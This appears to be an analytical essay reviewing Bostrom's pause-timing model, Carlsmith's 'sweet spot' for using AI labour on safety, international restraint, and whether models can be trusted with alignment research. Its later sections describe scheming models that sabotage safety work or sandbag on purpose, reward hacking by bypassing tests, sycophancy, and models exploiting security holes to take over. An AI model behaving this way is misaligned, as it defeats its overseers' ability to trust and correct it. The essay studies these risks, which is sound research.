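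Once waiting is an option, the question is whether safety research removes risk faster than ordinary causes kill people. A simplified version of his calculation fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and *m* the share of people who die each month from other causes. Waiting a month reduces *p* by some amount. It also means that the share *m* will never see the launch, and each of them would have had a chance of 1 − *p* of surviving it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

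monthly fall in *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*).

This is only an approximation, because it leaves out the value of the month itself and treats life after a successful launch as extremely long.

Suppose the risk *p* starts at 20% and decays continuously at a rate of 10% a month, while 0.1% of people die each month. In the first month of waiting, the risk falls by almost 2 percentage points, and deaths offset less than a tenth of a point of that gain. After a year, the risk is about 6% and is falling by about 0.6 points a month. The gain and the offset become equal when the risk reaches about 1%, after 30 months.

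The chance that a person alive at the start lives to see a successful launch is 80% if the launch is immediate, 93% after 12 months, 96% after 30 months and 94% after 60. With these numbers, rushing is much worse than waiting too long, because launching immediately instead of at the best time, 30 months, lowers the chance by 16 points, while waiting twice as long as that lowers it by about 2.

The best wait doesn't depend very strongly on the death rate. Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years of life implies that about 0.2% of people die each month, which shortens the best wait to 23 months. Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% a year lengthens it to about 35 months. The best wait depends far more on how long safety research can keep removing risk at the same rate.

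### Two phases and a burst of progress

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any further delay that people choose. In Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't yet know exactly what AGI will be like. Once they have it, they can test and adjust the real system. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", which he divides into four parts:

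1. For the first 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year.
2. For the next year, the rate is 25%.
3. For the five years after that, it is 5% or 10%, depending on the scenario.
4. From then on, it is 2%, because only fundamental research remains.

In most of the scenarios, research in Phase 1 reduces risk by 5% or 10% a year. The percentages are assumptions, chosen to show what happens if the easiest discoveries come first.

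These rates favor a late pause. Suppose the risk is 20% and people are willing to delay for 1.3 years. If they delay during Phase 1, at 5% a year, the risk falls to 18.7%. If they delay at the start of Phase 2, it falls to 10.5%. Bostrom also writes that a pause of a given length is likely to do much more good at a late stage, ideally once AGI is possible but before developers scale it up fully or deploy it generally.

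The table shows some of the pauses Bostrom calculates, counted from when AGI becomes available. The percentages at the top are the risks of catastrophe if developers could launch AGI today. In these four scenarios, research reduces risk by 5% a year in any years before AGI and in the third part of Phase 2.

| AGI becomes available | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
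| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same three pause lengths recur in the table because Bostrom assumes that the rate of progress changes at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the best pause often ends at one of these changes. If he had assumed a two-year burst of progress, many of the pauses would be longer. The table is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular pause length.

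A pause can also end while the system is still very dangerous. The 30-month example assumed that risk decays by 10% a month, about the same as Bostrom's 70% a year, but kept that rate constant. With his schedule and the same starting risk and death rate, the simplified rule gives a stopping time of 1.3 years, when the risk is still about 10%. People would launch then because research had become too slow to justify more waiting, even though they had not shown that the system was safe.

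### How much does Bostrom rely on AI doing the research?

The burst of safety progress comes mainly from having the actual system to examine. Bostrom says researchers could "potentially" use the system's own abilities to speed up safety work, and he expects advanced AI tools to assist them in the second part of Phase 2. But he combines every source of progress into a single rate, so his results don't show how much of the burst would disappear without AI labour.

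The distinction affects when the pause should begin. If the benefit comes from studying the system, it begins when the system exists, even if the system is a poor researcher. If the benefit comes from AI labour, it could begin earlier, when weaker models can run useful experiments but nobody has built AGI. In Bostrom's model, those weaker models could at most speed up progress in Phase 1, and so reduce the advantage of waiting for Phase 2.

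His model also supports speeding up Phase 1, if possible, before pausing. Suppose AGI would normally take five years and the risk today is 20%. If people can't change the date of AGI, they should pause for 9.4 months after it arrives, which leaves a risk of about 9.4% at launch. If they can speed up Phase 1, they should get to AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 10.5%. They would launch four and a half years earlier and accept roughly one extra percentage point of risk.

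In the model, skipping five years of preparation does so little harm because the burst cuts risk by the same proportion however well researchers have prepared. That assumption is doubtful, because researchers may need years of work on weaker models to develop the tools that would make the first months with AGI productive. Bowman's list of preparations for Anthropic reflects this view. If he is right, the burst would cut risk by less if researchers hurried through Phase 1.

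The acceleration result also depends on the starting risk. If AGI would take five years and the risk today is 80%, the best launch date is the same whether or not people can speed up Phase 1. Someone very pessimistic about alignment can therefore accept much of Bostrom's model without accepting his advice to move quickly towards AGI.

### Changing the length of the pause

AI that is close to AGI could make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping people produce biological weapons or by provoking a war. Bostrom finds that if AGI is available now and the risk is 20%, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Better medicine has the opposite effect. If the death rate during the pause fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

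Carlsmith mentions the spread of biological weapons as a reason to pause earlier. A late pause would also hold back more advanced AI that might have helped with defence.

Bostrom also models what happens when nobody knows how risky the system is. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another 20%, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Such tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing lets people launch about two years earlier on average, at slightly higher risk.

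People should therefore choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. This resembles Carlsmith's proposed safety standard, which developers must meet before each step. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision, so his model has the same weakness as any promise to slow down later.

The calculations assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for a leading developer to use up its lead, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any current lead is only a few months. A developer could on its own manage some of the shorter pauses in his table. For a pause of 1.3 years, it would need rivals to cooperate or governments to step in.

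Governments could make the pause last longer, but Bostrom fears that they might exempt military projects or keep the restrictions too long. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. A late slowdown would need an exception for the data centres that run AI models doing research.

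A pause might also never end. People often put off a frightening step each time the date arrives. Bostrom adds that even people whose preferences stay consistent over time could keep delaying as a group. If the decision-makers at any given time are neither very old nor very ill, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries it could happen if a single developer or an international body decides when to take the step.

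### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so philosophers would call his model *person-affecting*. It excludes the loss of all later generations from the harm of a catastrophe. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters objected to this exclusion more than to anything else.

The researcher Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive today care about things the model leaves out: they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He said the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a planner choose the date of the operation. He also expected readers to treat a narrow calculation as a general argument for acceleration.

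Bostrom replied that he did not think this was the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse after considering everything. He thought it might be part of a more complicated view, so its implications were worth working out. On particular points, he answered that people also love their parents, which favours an earlier launch, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that a wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, and agreed that some readers would probably misuse the paper.

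Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly. He compared the view to advising a person who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others die as a result. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. He thought the assumptions had settled the answer before Bostrom did any calculations. He also complained that the paper often drops its qualifications, for example when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying for whom.

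Bostrom pointed out that the title limits the paper to existing people. He also argued that governments act more to serve their present citizens than to give equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for current voters than on distant generations and often leave those generations with debt. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He expected almost any politician to be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children.

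Habryka is right that Bostrom's evidence doesn't establish the assumption. A government that gives future people a small weight could still value human survival very highly, because there may be so many of them. But Bostrom never claims that his model describes what governments should do overall, and he says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people killed. But if a fifth of humanity dies, the survivors can have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's continuation should therefore consider the 20% chance of extinction worse, and want a lower risk before launch than the model implies.

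Another commenter argued that permanent servitude would be worse than death, and that most of humanity could end up in it if developers succeed in making AI obey a few powerful people. The model does not include this outcome. Adding it would make a careless launch less attractive but would not always justify a longer pause, since alignment research might reduce the risk of extinction while making that kind of control easier.

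Several people asked why society should gamble on superintelligence when it could preserve the dying by cryonics, freezing their bodies in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, though he thought few people would choose to be frozen. He added that AI might speed up such medicine before anyone built superintelligence, which he saw as another reason to hold any pause "as late as possible".

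Counting future generations affects how long the pause should last more than when it should happen. Bostrom wants to hurry through Phase 1 because people alive today are dying. That reason becomes much weaker if the survival of all later generations is also at stake. But his reason for pausing in Phase 2 still applies, because research goes fastest when researchers have the real system to study. A person who cares mostly about the distant future would want many more months of delay. If rivals or voters allowed only a few, that person would still have reason to save most of them for Phase 2, provided they trusted themselves to use them then.

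## What did the "AI for AI safety" argument add?

Bostrom's pause starts when AGI becomes available, whether or not it could overpower the people studying it. In two essays from 2025, Carlsmith described a range of AI capability in which it might be better to slow down. The upper limit of that range is where AI could take control from humanity.

### The frontier and the safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith treats AI capability as a single quantity and gives every developer two positions on the scale. The *capability frontier* is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The *safety range* ends at the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. A developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range, and three abilities, which he calls *security factors*, determine whether it can:

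- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It extends the safety range, for example through better control over what a system wants or tighter limits on what it can do.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step would be. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and safety cases.
- *Capability restraint* can come from one company's caution, an agreement between several, or a law.

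He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. A heat lamp melts the slime safely, and a weak torch helps the explorers see it. They also have to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. When there are many developers, each has its own frontier and safety range, so even if one company is careful, a less careful rival can still cause the disaster.

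How much of each ability people need depends on how hard alignment is, which they can't choose. Carlsmith doesn't demand a plan that would work in every case. He thinks, for example, that putting too much effort into provably safe systems could take resources from methods that are less certain but more practical. But he is disturbed by how many approaches seem to imply that "our plan is to die" if the problem is hard.

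OpenAI's 2023 plan was almost entirely about safety progress and ways to measure it. Carlsmith treated restraint in AI development as a separate ability that people can build in advance, possibly with AI's help.

### Using one loop to control the other

*AI for AI safety*, published in March 2025, covers more than automated alignment research. Carlsmith uses the phrase for any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to improve the security factors, without assuming that people must first make a radical advance in alignment. He considers automated alignment research the most important example. Models could also fix security holes that a rogue AI might exploit, test for dangerous abilities, or help rival governments negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

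These uses drive the safety feedback loop, in which safe access to capable AI helps people handle the next system. The loop can keep up with the capability loop by extending the safety range faster than the frontier advances. It can also help people hold the frontier back.

If the capability frontier stops advancing, the safety feedback loop also stops getting better models, as Carlsmith notes in a footnote. Researchers can still use all the labour that existing models can supply. Letting the frontier advance slowly would preserve some of the feedback, but would be riskier than stopping it.

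Connor Leahy and colleagues argued in 2024 that plans to align AI in stages contain an "ordering error", because developers need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. Good had raised the same difficulty in 1965 when he wrote about a "docile" machine. Carlsmith's sweet spot is a possible way around it.

### A range with an upper limit

The *sweet spot* has to meet two conditions:

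1. The most advanced models are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get them to do the work.
2. The models have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

In this range, a model can be useful before anyone knows whether its goals are good, because it couldn't take over even if it tried. People would still have to find out whether its research was sound.

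The upper limit of the sweet spot depends on the precautions as well as the models. Better-secured data centres and closer monitoring would raise it, and AI can help with both. People could widen the sweet spot this way without changing the models.

Carlsmith wrote that some existing strategies have roughly this structure:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create one.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
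3. Be able to get useful safety work out of the models.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that things are much better afterwards.

He associated the structure with Shlegeris and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, though he wasn't sure they would accept the description.

OpenAI's 2023 plan had most of this, but the company didn't plan to stay at the level of its first automated researcher. Carlsmith's version requires somebody to slow development down.

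The target is different too. OpenAI's "roughly human-level" describes how useful a system is, and Carlsmith adds a limit on how dangerous it can be. A model that was a mediocre alignment researcher but a brilliant hacker might fall short of OpenAI's target but already exceed Carlsmith's limit.

A slowdown before the sweet spot would get less help from AI, and one after it would involve working with systems that could take over. Carlsmith still found no decisive argument for concentrating restraint in the sweet spot, partly because practicing restraint earlier might make it easier later. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than any earlier stage. Precautions may be the only thing stopping the models from taking over, and a developer could assign the models to capability research.

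### The "spicy zone"

Carlsmith calls the range above the upper limit the *spicy zone*. AI systems in this zone could disempower humanity, and people depend on them choosing not to. The danger is greater if there are more ways to take over, if each is easier, or if fewer AI systems would have to cooperate.

People could still use AI for safety work in this zone, but only if they had learned enough about controlling AI systems' motives. Carlsmith thinks limiting a superintelligence's options probably won't be enough to make it safe. If he is right, anyone who intends to build superintelligent agents will eventually have to leave the sweet spot, so the research done there must produce AI systems whose motives people can trust.

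One commenter on the essay thought that all but one or two of Carlsmith's examples of AI already helping with alignment were ways to limit what a model can do. Such work can widen the sweet spot but does little to make it safe to leave. A long slowdown could therefore produce a lot of safety research and still leave the most important part undone.

### How the range could fail to help

The time developers have in the sweet spot depends on the range of capability it covers and how fast the frontier advances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models become very useful for safety work at a capability of 60 and could take over at 80. If the frontier rises by two points a month, developers have ten months. If AI triples that pace, they have a little over three months, and if they slow it to half a point a month, they have 40. If precautions kept models from being able to take over until they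 reached 90, developers would have 15 months at the original pace.

There may be no sweet spot. If models could already take over at 60, people would never have a model that was both very useful and safely contained. Slowing down at any particular level wouldn't solve this, so people would need better precautions, a way to get more out of weaker models, or a different plan.

**The range may exist but be too narrow for the speed of progress.** A slowdown is the natural remedy, but it has to start quickly. If AI advances six points a month and a government takes three months to act, 18 of the range's 20 points will be gone before the slowdown begins.

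People might also be unable to get the work out of models that can do it. Carlsmith expects trouble mainly because people may be unable to judge the research and models may sabotage it. In the example, if researchers can't get good safety work from a model until it reaches 78, they have one month left at the original pace. More time would help only if they used it to learn how to get good work from the models.

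Carlsmith adds in a footnote that people may be unable to tell when they are in the sweet spot. For example, if a cautious developer estimates the upper limit at 80, give or take ten points, it would have to stop at 70 and give up half the range.

Different kinds of safety work may also have different ranges. Carlsmith suggests that models may be able to help with coordination before they can help with alignment research. They may also be able to help early with forecasting, because developers can check forecasts against events and use the results to train the model. In his next essay, Carlsmith judges forecasting and cybersecurity easier to evaluate than the more philosophical parts of alignment research.

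The order in which models gain these abilities could matter a great deal. If models could help verify an international agreement at 50, governments might have it working by the time alignment research became possible at 60. But better verification doesn't make a government want an agreement. Carlsmith noted in 2026 that restraint depends especially on human interests and decisions, so it may be harder to speed up with large amounts of AI labour.

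He also worries about the opposite order, in which AI automates capability research long before it can do much for safety. If that tripled the pace from 50 onwards, developers would reach the sweet spot in less than two months instead of five, leaving them little time to prepare.

### A map of the debate or of the problem?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, found the essay irritating when it first came out and later explained why in the comments. He thought Carlsmith had classified what people say about AI for AI safety well, but not the difficulties they would face. For example, Carlsmith ends by sorting the main "objections" into groups. Wentworth agreed that the objections he heard mostly fell into those groups, but thought that patterns in a debate mainly reflect social dynamics and are only loosely connected to how future AI systems will behave.

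Carlsmith accepted that the essay risked relying too much on the existing debate, and asked where it had lost touch with reality. Wentworth pointed first to the word "objections". Carlsmith agreed that it is generally better to write about ways of failing than about objections, but asked whether the section had missed anything important or made a substantive mistake.

Wentworth also criticised the essay's model. He accepted measuring capability on a single scale in a toy model, but thought the safety range was ambiguous. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or what the company could manage given how well its staff actually work together, which might be much less. He asked whose range and whose frontier people should watch, since survival depends on every developer. He also doubted that it made sense to treat the range and the frontier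 as separate when they affect each other.

Carlsmith replied that he had already mentioned several of these complications in *Paths and waystations* but had left them out of the model to keep it simple. He thought the choice was partly a matter of taste and invited better proposals.

The ambiguity Wentworth criticizes would matter to anyone trying to enforce a slowdown, though it doesn't show that the sweet spot is a mistake. A limit that assumes a perfectly run company would be too high for a real one. Carlsmith's definition partly avoids this problem because it refers to the precautions people have actually taken. But he gives no way to measure either end of the range, so a regulator would still have to work out where to stop.

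### Carlsmith on restraint in 2026

In 2025, Carlsmith's main concern about restraint was that there might be too little of it. He doubted that people could achieve a lot, such as a long global pause, and thought that strategies relying only on restraint or human research needed a strong case. Automated alignment research appealed to him partly because it would reduce the time needed for alignment work.

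Carlsmith then left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he planned to help design Claude's character. In March 2026, speaking only for himself, he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He examines whether restraint could work in practice, beginning with a reason to think the race between countries might be easier to stop than people assume.

Carlsmith gives an example in which that race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. In the example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

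To compare the choices, suppose that the country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are invented, but with Carlsmith's probabilities they give the following averages:

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| Country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

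The country should do whatever its rival does, whether that is racing or holding back. If the rival sees things the same way, neither gains by being the first to break a pause. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side needs to trust the other, and Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will race can help bring that about.

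The result depends on both sides believing in the danger. If the country thinks its own rush carries only a 20% risk, rushing while its rival waits is worth 80, more than the 67.5 it gets from holding back. With these values, it will hold back only if it puts that risk above 32.5%. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the risk might rush regardless and might not even want an agreement. In this example, persuading governments of the danger is therefore as important as designing the treaty.

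Each side must also be able to tell that the other is holding back. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of this for at least a few years by monitoring computing power, because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. The coalition could also tighten its limits on computing power as better algorithms made each chip more useful.

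He is much less hopeful about pauses that last for decades. Governments can't easily confirm that a rival has stopped research on algorithms, so each may continue its own in secret. Suspecting rivals of this could lead governments to leave an agreement early or never sign one. But he expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research.

The 2025 steps include staying in the sweet spot as long as possible, which suggests one long stop. Carlsmith prefers a safety standard at each new level of capability, so developers might stop several times, including after they had left the sweet spot. They would also need a way to get permission to continue, which leads to one of his main worries.

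Rival countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust with their secrets, so they may end up with a single joint project, or one country may use military power to hold back the rest. Either outcome could leave very few people in control of advanced AI. Restraint could also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones. Carlsmith thinks some safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit that risk.

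He therefore accepts that a particular form of restraint may not be worthwhile even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Because other catastrophes can happen while people wait, he also thinks it can be a mistake to demand a formal proof of safety, or almost complete agreement among experts, before development resumes.

He still supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, including between the United States and China. He argues that the political climate could change as AI transforms the world, and repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The example shows how much countries can do once they agree that a threat is real, but it is weaker evidence that they will agree about AI, since the Allies were fighting an enemy they could see.

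Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up technical work and concentrate on an international ban. He thinks technical work on alignment makes the difference in some realistic futures, both with and without substantial restraint. If a pause can hold for only a few years, people will need usable alignment methods by the time it ends.

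## Can models be trusted with alignment research before alignment is solved?

Some critics think the plan fails at any speed of development because it requires trusting models before alignment is solved. If they are right, a late slowdown would begin when models were already dangerous but still not trustworthy enough to help.

Yudkowsky made the case at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wasn't asking for perfect safety. He would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument runs roughly like this:

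1. A weak AI can be safe, but so is a sponge. Neither prevents another company from building a dangerous AI six months later.
2. Preventing that takes a "pivotal act", one very large task that stops all the other developers. People can't manage it unaided, or they could do it today.
3. An AI that can manage it knows things people don't, so they can't work out all the consequences of its plan in advance.
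4. People therefore have to make the AI trustworthy beforehand, and they have to succeed on the first try, because a failure at that level of intelligence would kill everyone.

He concluded that no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world. This creates a dilemma for alignment research, because a model that can solve alignment may already be dangerous and a safe model may be no help.

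Research isn't quite a pivotal act, though, because a paper doesn't stop anyone by itself, and people can study it for as long as their rivals allow. In a late slowdown, governments or companies would hold other developers back, a job Yudkowsky gives to the AI. He doubts that governments or companies could do it for long. According to *AGI Ruin*, restraint by powerful developers only postpones the danger unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops worldwide.

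The "ordering error" that Connor Leahy and his co-authors see in such plans leads to the same dilemma. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues expect that AI able to do everything a person does on a computer will also do AI research, and will then quickly become superintelligent. That would leave little time between the first AI that is useful for research and one that nobody can control. They also think that living safely with such systems requires Nobel-level breakthroughs in fields that resist scientific understanding. An AI with modest abilities might not get far with those.

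The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to halt AI development. *The Problem*, its later statement of the case, points out that Anthropic has associated its ASL-4 level with AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Bowman describes that level as also including near-human autonomy, so a model might become a useful researcher and a serious danger at about the same stage.

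Carlsmith answers that developers only need to solve enough of alignment first to build his alignment MVP, an AI that does research safely at the level of top human experts. Building it can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet the same standard. So if people could eventually align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. He thinks building the MVP is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, but acknowledges that people can dispute this.

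A commenter on the essay worried about an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work is done before the automated researcher exists and which is done after. If most of the hard problems have to be solved before then, the automated researcher will come too late to help much.

Carlsmith divides what could go wrong into three problems:

- **Evaluation failure.** People can't tell good alignment research from bad. A model might recommend a training method that seems to remove deception but actually teaches models to hide it, and reviewers might approve it.
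- **Differential sabotage.** A model with its own aims does worse work on safety in particular. Asked to speed up training and to design a test for hidden goals, it might do the first job well and the second badly, much as Agent-4 does in the scenario *AI 2027*.
- **Dangerous rogue options.** A model able to help could also seize power. For example, a model that finds security holes so that people can fix them could use the holes itself.

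### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Evaluation can fail even if the model has no bad intentions. Leike's main reply is that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people can use a model's ideas even if they could never have come up with them.

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Carlsmith offers factoring as a possible example of work that people can check without knowing anything about who did it.

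Alignment research is harder to check. Leike had imagined a model that produced a million ideas, from which people would pick out a good one. Suppose 100 of the million are good, and reviewers approve all of those but also 1% of the bad ones. They will approve about 10,000 bad ideas, so only about 1% of the approved ideas will be good. For half to be good, reviewers could approve no more than one bad idea in 10,000. A second check with the same error rate would achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, which is one reason experiments are valuable. A second panel of reviewers with the same training and blind spots would help much less.

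Another commenter pointed out a gap in the argument. People can usually verify a model's answer when it names something missing from an analysis, but not when it says that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for safety work, because a claim that a system is safe includes the claim that nobody has overlooked a danger.

Carlsmith gives three examples of how judging a model's work can fail without sabotage. The model may be *sycophantic*, producing work that appeals to its reviewers' biases. It may cheat to get a good score (*reward hacking*), for instance by bypassing a test of its code. Or its reviewers may have no idea what to think of the work. Human errors are also systematic, as *AGI Ruin* emphasises, so a model that learns from people's ratings will learn to exploit those errors.

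*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automating alignment research could lead to catastrophe even if the AI agents doing it have no intention of sabotaging anything. The agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, and developers could then release a misaligned AI by mistake. The paper attributes this danger to the many fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research.

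### Judging the researcher as well as the research

People rarely judge work only by its content. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an *output*, such as a paper, from judging the *process* that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

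The distinction weakens the comparison between AI research and human research. A scientist who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so the review only has to catch honest mistakes. People may lack that assurance with a model, and the same review is then weaker evidence that the work is correct.

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. This supports part of Leike's claim, since using a solution would be far easier than finding it. But the people in Yudkowsky's scenario know that the textbook is right, whereas one written by a model might contain methods that look equally simple and fail.

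Researchers can look for evidence about the process in two main ways. The first is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. Carlsmith gives an example with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can check only the first two. Researchers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment uses the same idea. The second way is to examine the model's reasoning and internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

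He accepts that the physics test fails if the model deliberately misleads the people running it. One commenter thought it could fail even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The model may have learned to produce whatever looks good to people. On levels 1 and 2 such output is also correct, but on level 3 it may not be, and people couldn't predict this from the model's earlier successes.

People can also use AI to help them judge the output directly, an approach called scalable oversight. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far this can go, and worries that it may not help much with very difficult work. He doesn't expect a large team of ordinary online workers to be able to evaluate a new result in string theory, even if the job is split into small pieces and AI systems debate the relevant points for them. But human experts wouldn't be quite so outmatched by an automated researcher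 at the level of top experts, and he considers checking one substantially easier than checking a superintelligence.

Experts disagree even about which human alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, though both were honest and neither was an alien. The two disagreed about amplification in 2018, for example. A developer who wants research "at the level of top experts" therefore has to choose which experts to use as the standard. If that choice is mistaken, a model can inherit the mistake before it does any research.

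### Experimental and conceptual research

Carlsmith is more optimistic about some kinds of alignment research than others, depending on how people can check them:

| How people check the work | Typical question | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Did the score improve? | Making a model cheat less often on a test |
| Normal science | Do the experiments support the explanation? | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
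| Thought and argument | Is the reasoning convincing? | Deciding whether a whole safety strategy would work |

He calls work in the last row *conceptual* because of how people have to evaluate it. The other two kinds can require just as much imagination. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

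Humanity has a good record of judging normal science, and experimental alignment research has some advantages over other sciences. AI researchers can read and alter any part of a model, while neuroscientists can measure only a little of what happens in a living brain. Alignment experiments also run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than experiments to make models more capable, though that could change if researchers had to repeat the first and most expensive stage of training many times.

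People doing conceptual work think, argue and reach a view, but often never find out who was right. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy, forecasting the far future and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good, even when they disagree about the answers, but he finds that only partly reassuring.

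He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve people's ability to judge conceptual research. The automated researchers could run many tests of methods for supervising AI, such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Train a model only on information up to a certain date, and see whether people can get it to forecast later events accurately.
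- Put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether help from AI lets them find it.

Because the people running each test already know the answer, they could see which methods help and which merely make people more confident. If a method worked in many fields, developers would have a reason to try it on conceptual alignment research.

This plan can work before anyone solves the conceptual problems because, as Carlsmith notes, people may be able to automate physics research without first making much progress in physics. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

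One commenter thought he had drawn the line in the wrong place, because ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter after its release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the two experiments would reproduce both figures. The commenter thought one of the experiments had measured something else, and that somebody had to notice the hidden assumption. The commenter expected some experimental alignment papers to contain the same kind of error.

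Carlsmith replied that noticing the assumption takes conceptual thinking, but that other scientists can test it once somebody suggests it. The commenter doubted that people could reliably train a model to make such suggestions, or tell how many it had failed to make. Carlsmith's best defence on that point was that developers face the same difficulty in automating other sciences.

The proposal is weakest on questions that no test can answer in time. Researchers can't safely find out whether a superintelligence will seize power by giving it a real chance to do so. Carlsmith thinks they may still be able to predict its behaviour from other evidence, and compares this to knowing that a friend won't stab anyone before handing him a knife. But people have long experience of how friends behave with knives, whereas the evidence about the first superintelligence would come from weaker systems. *AGI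 Ruin* warns that some problems may appear only once a system really can overpower its makers. Someone would have to do conceptual research to judge whether the earlier evidence still applied.

### Research by a model with its own aims

The problems discussed so far assume that the model is trying to do the work, or at least to get a good review. A model may instead have long-term aims of its own and pretend to cooperate until it can pursue them, which researchers call *scheming*. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. Ordinary checks are enough for a manager who expects honest mistakes and perhaps some effort to get a good appraisal, but a manager who suspects the employee of wanting the company to fail needs much stricter ones.

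The good record of normal science is less reassuring here, because scientists have rarely had to guard against colleagues trying to mislead the whole field. Carlsmith asks whether a team of biologists slightly better than today's best could convince everyone that they had cured cancer when they hadn't. He doesn't claim to know, but he thinks experiments and proofs would make such a deception harder than arguments would.

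A scheming model could also do mediocre work on purpose. Even reviewers who rejected all bad research couldn't obtain a breakthrough that the model withheld. Such a model may look the same as one that isn't yet good enough, so a developer waiting for models to become capable alignment researchers could start its slowdown late.
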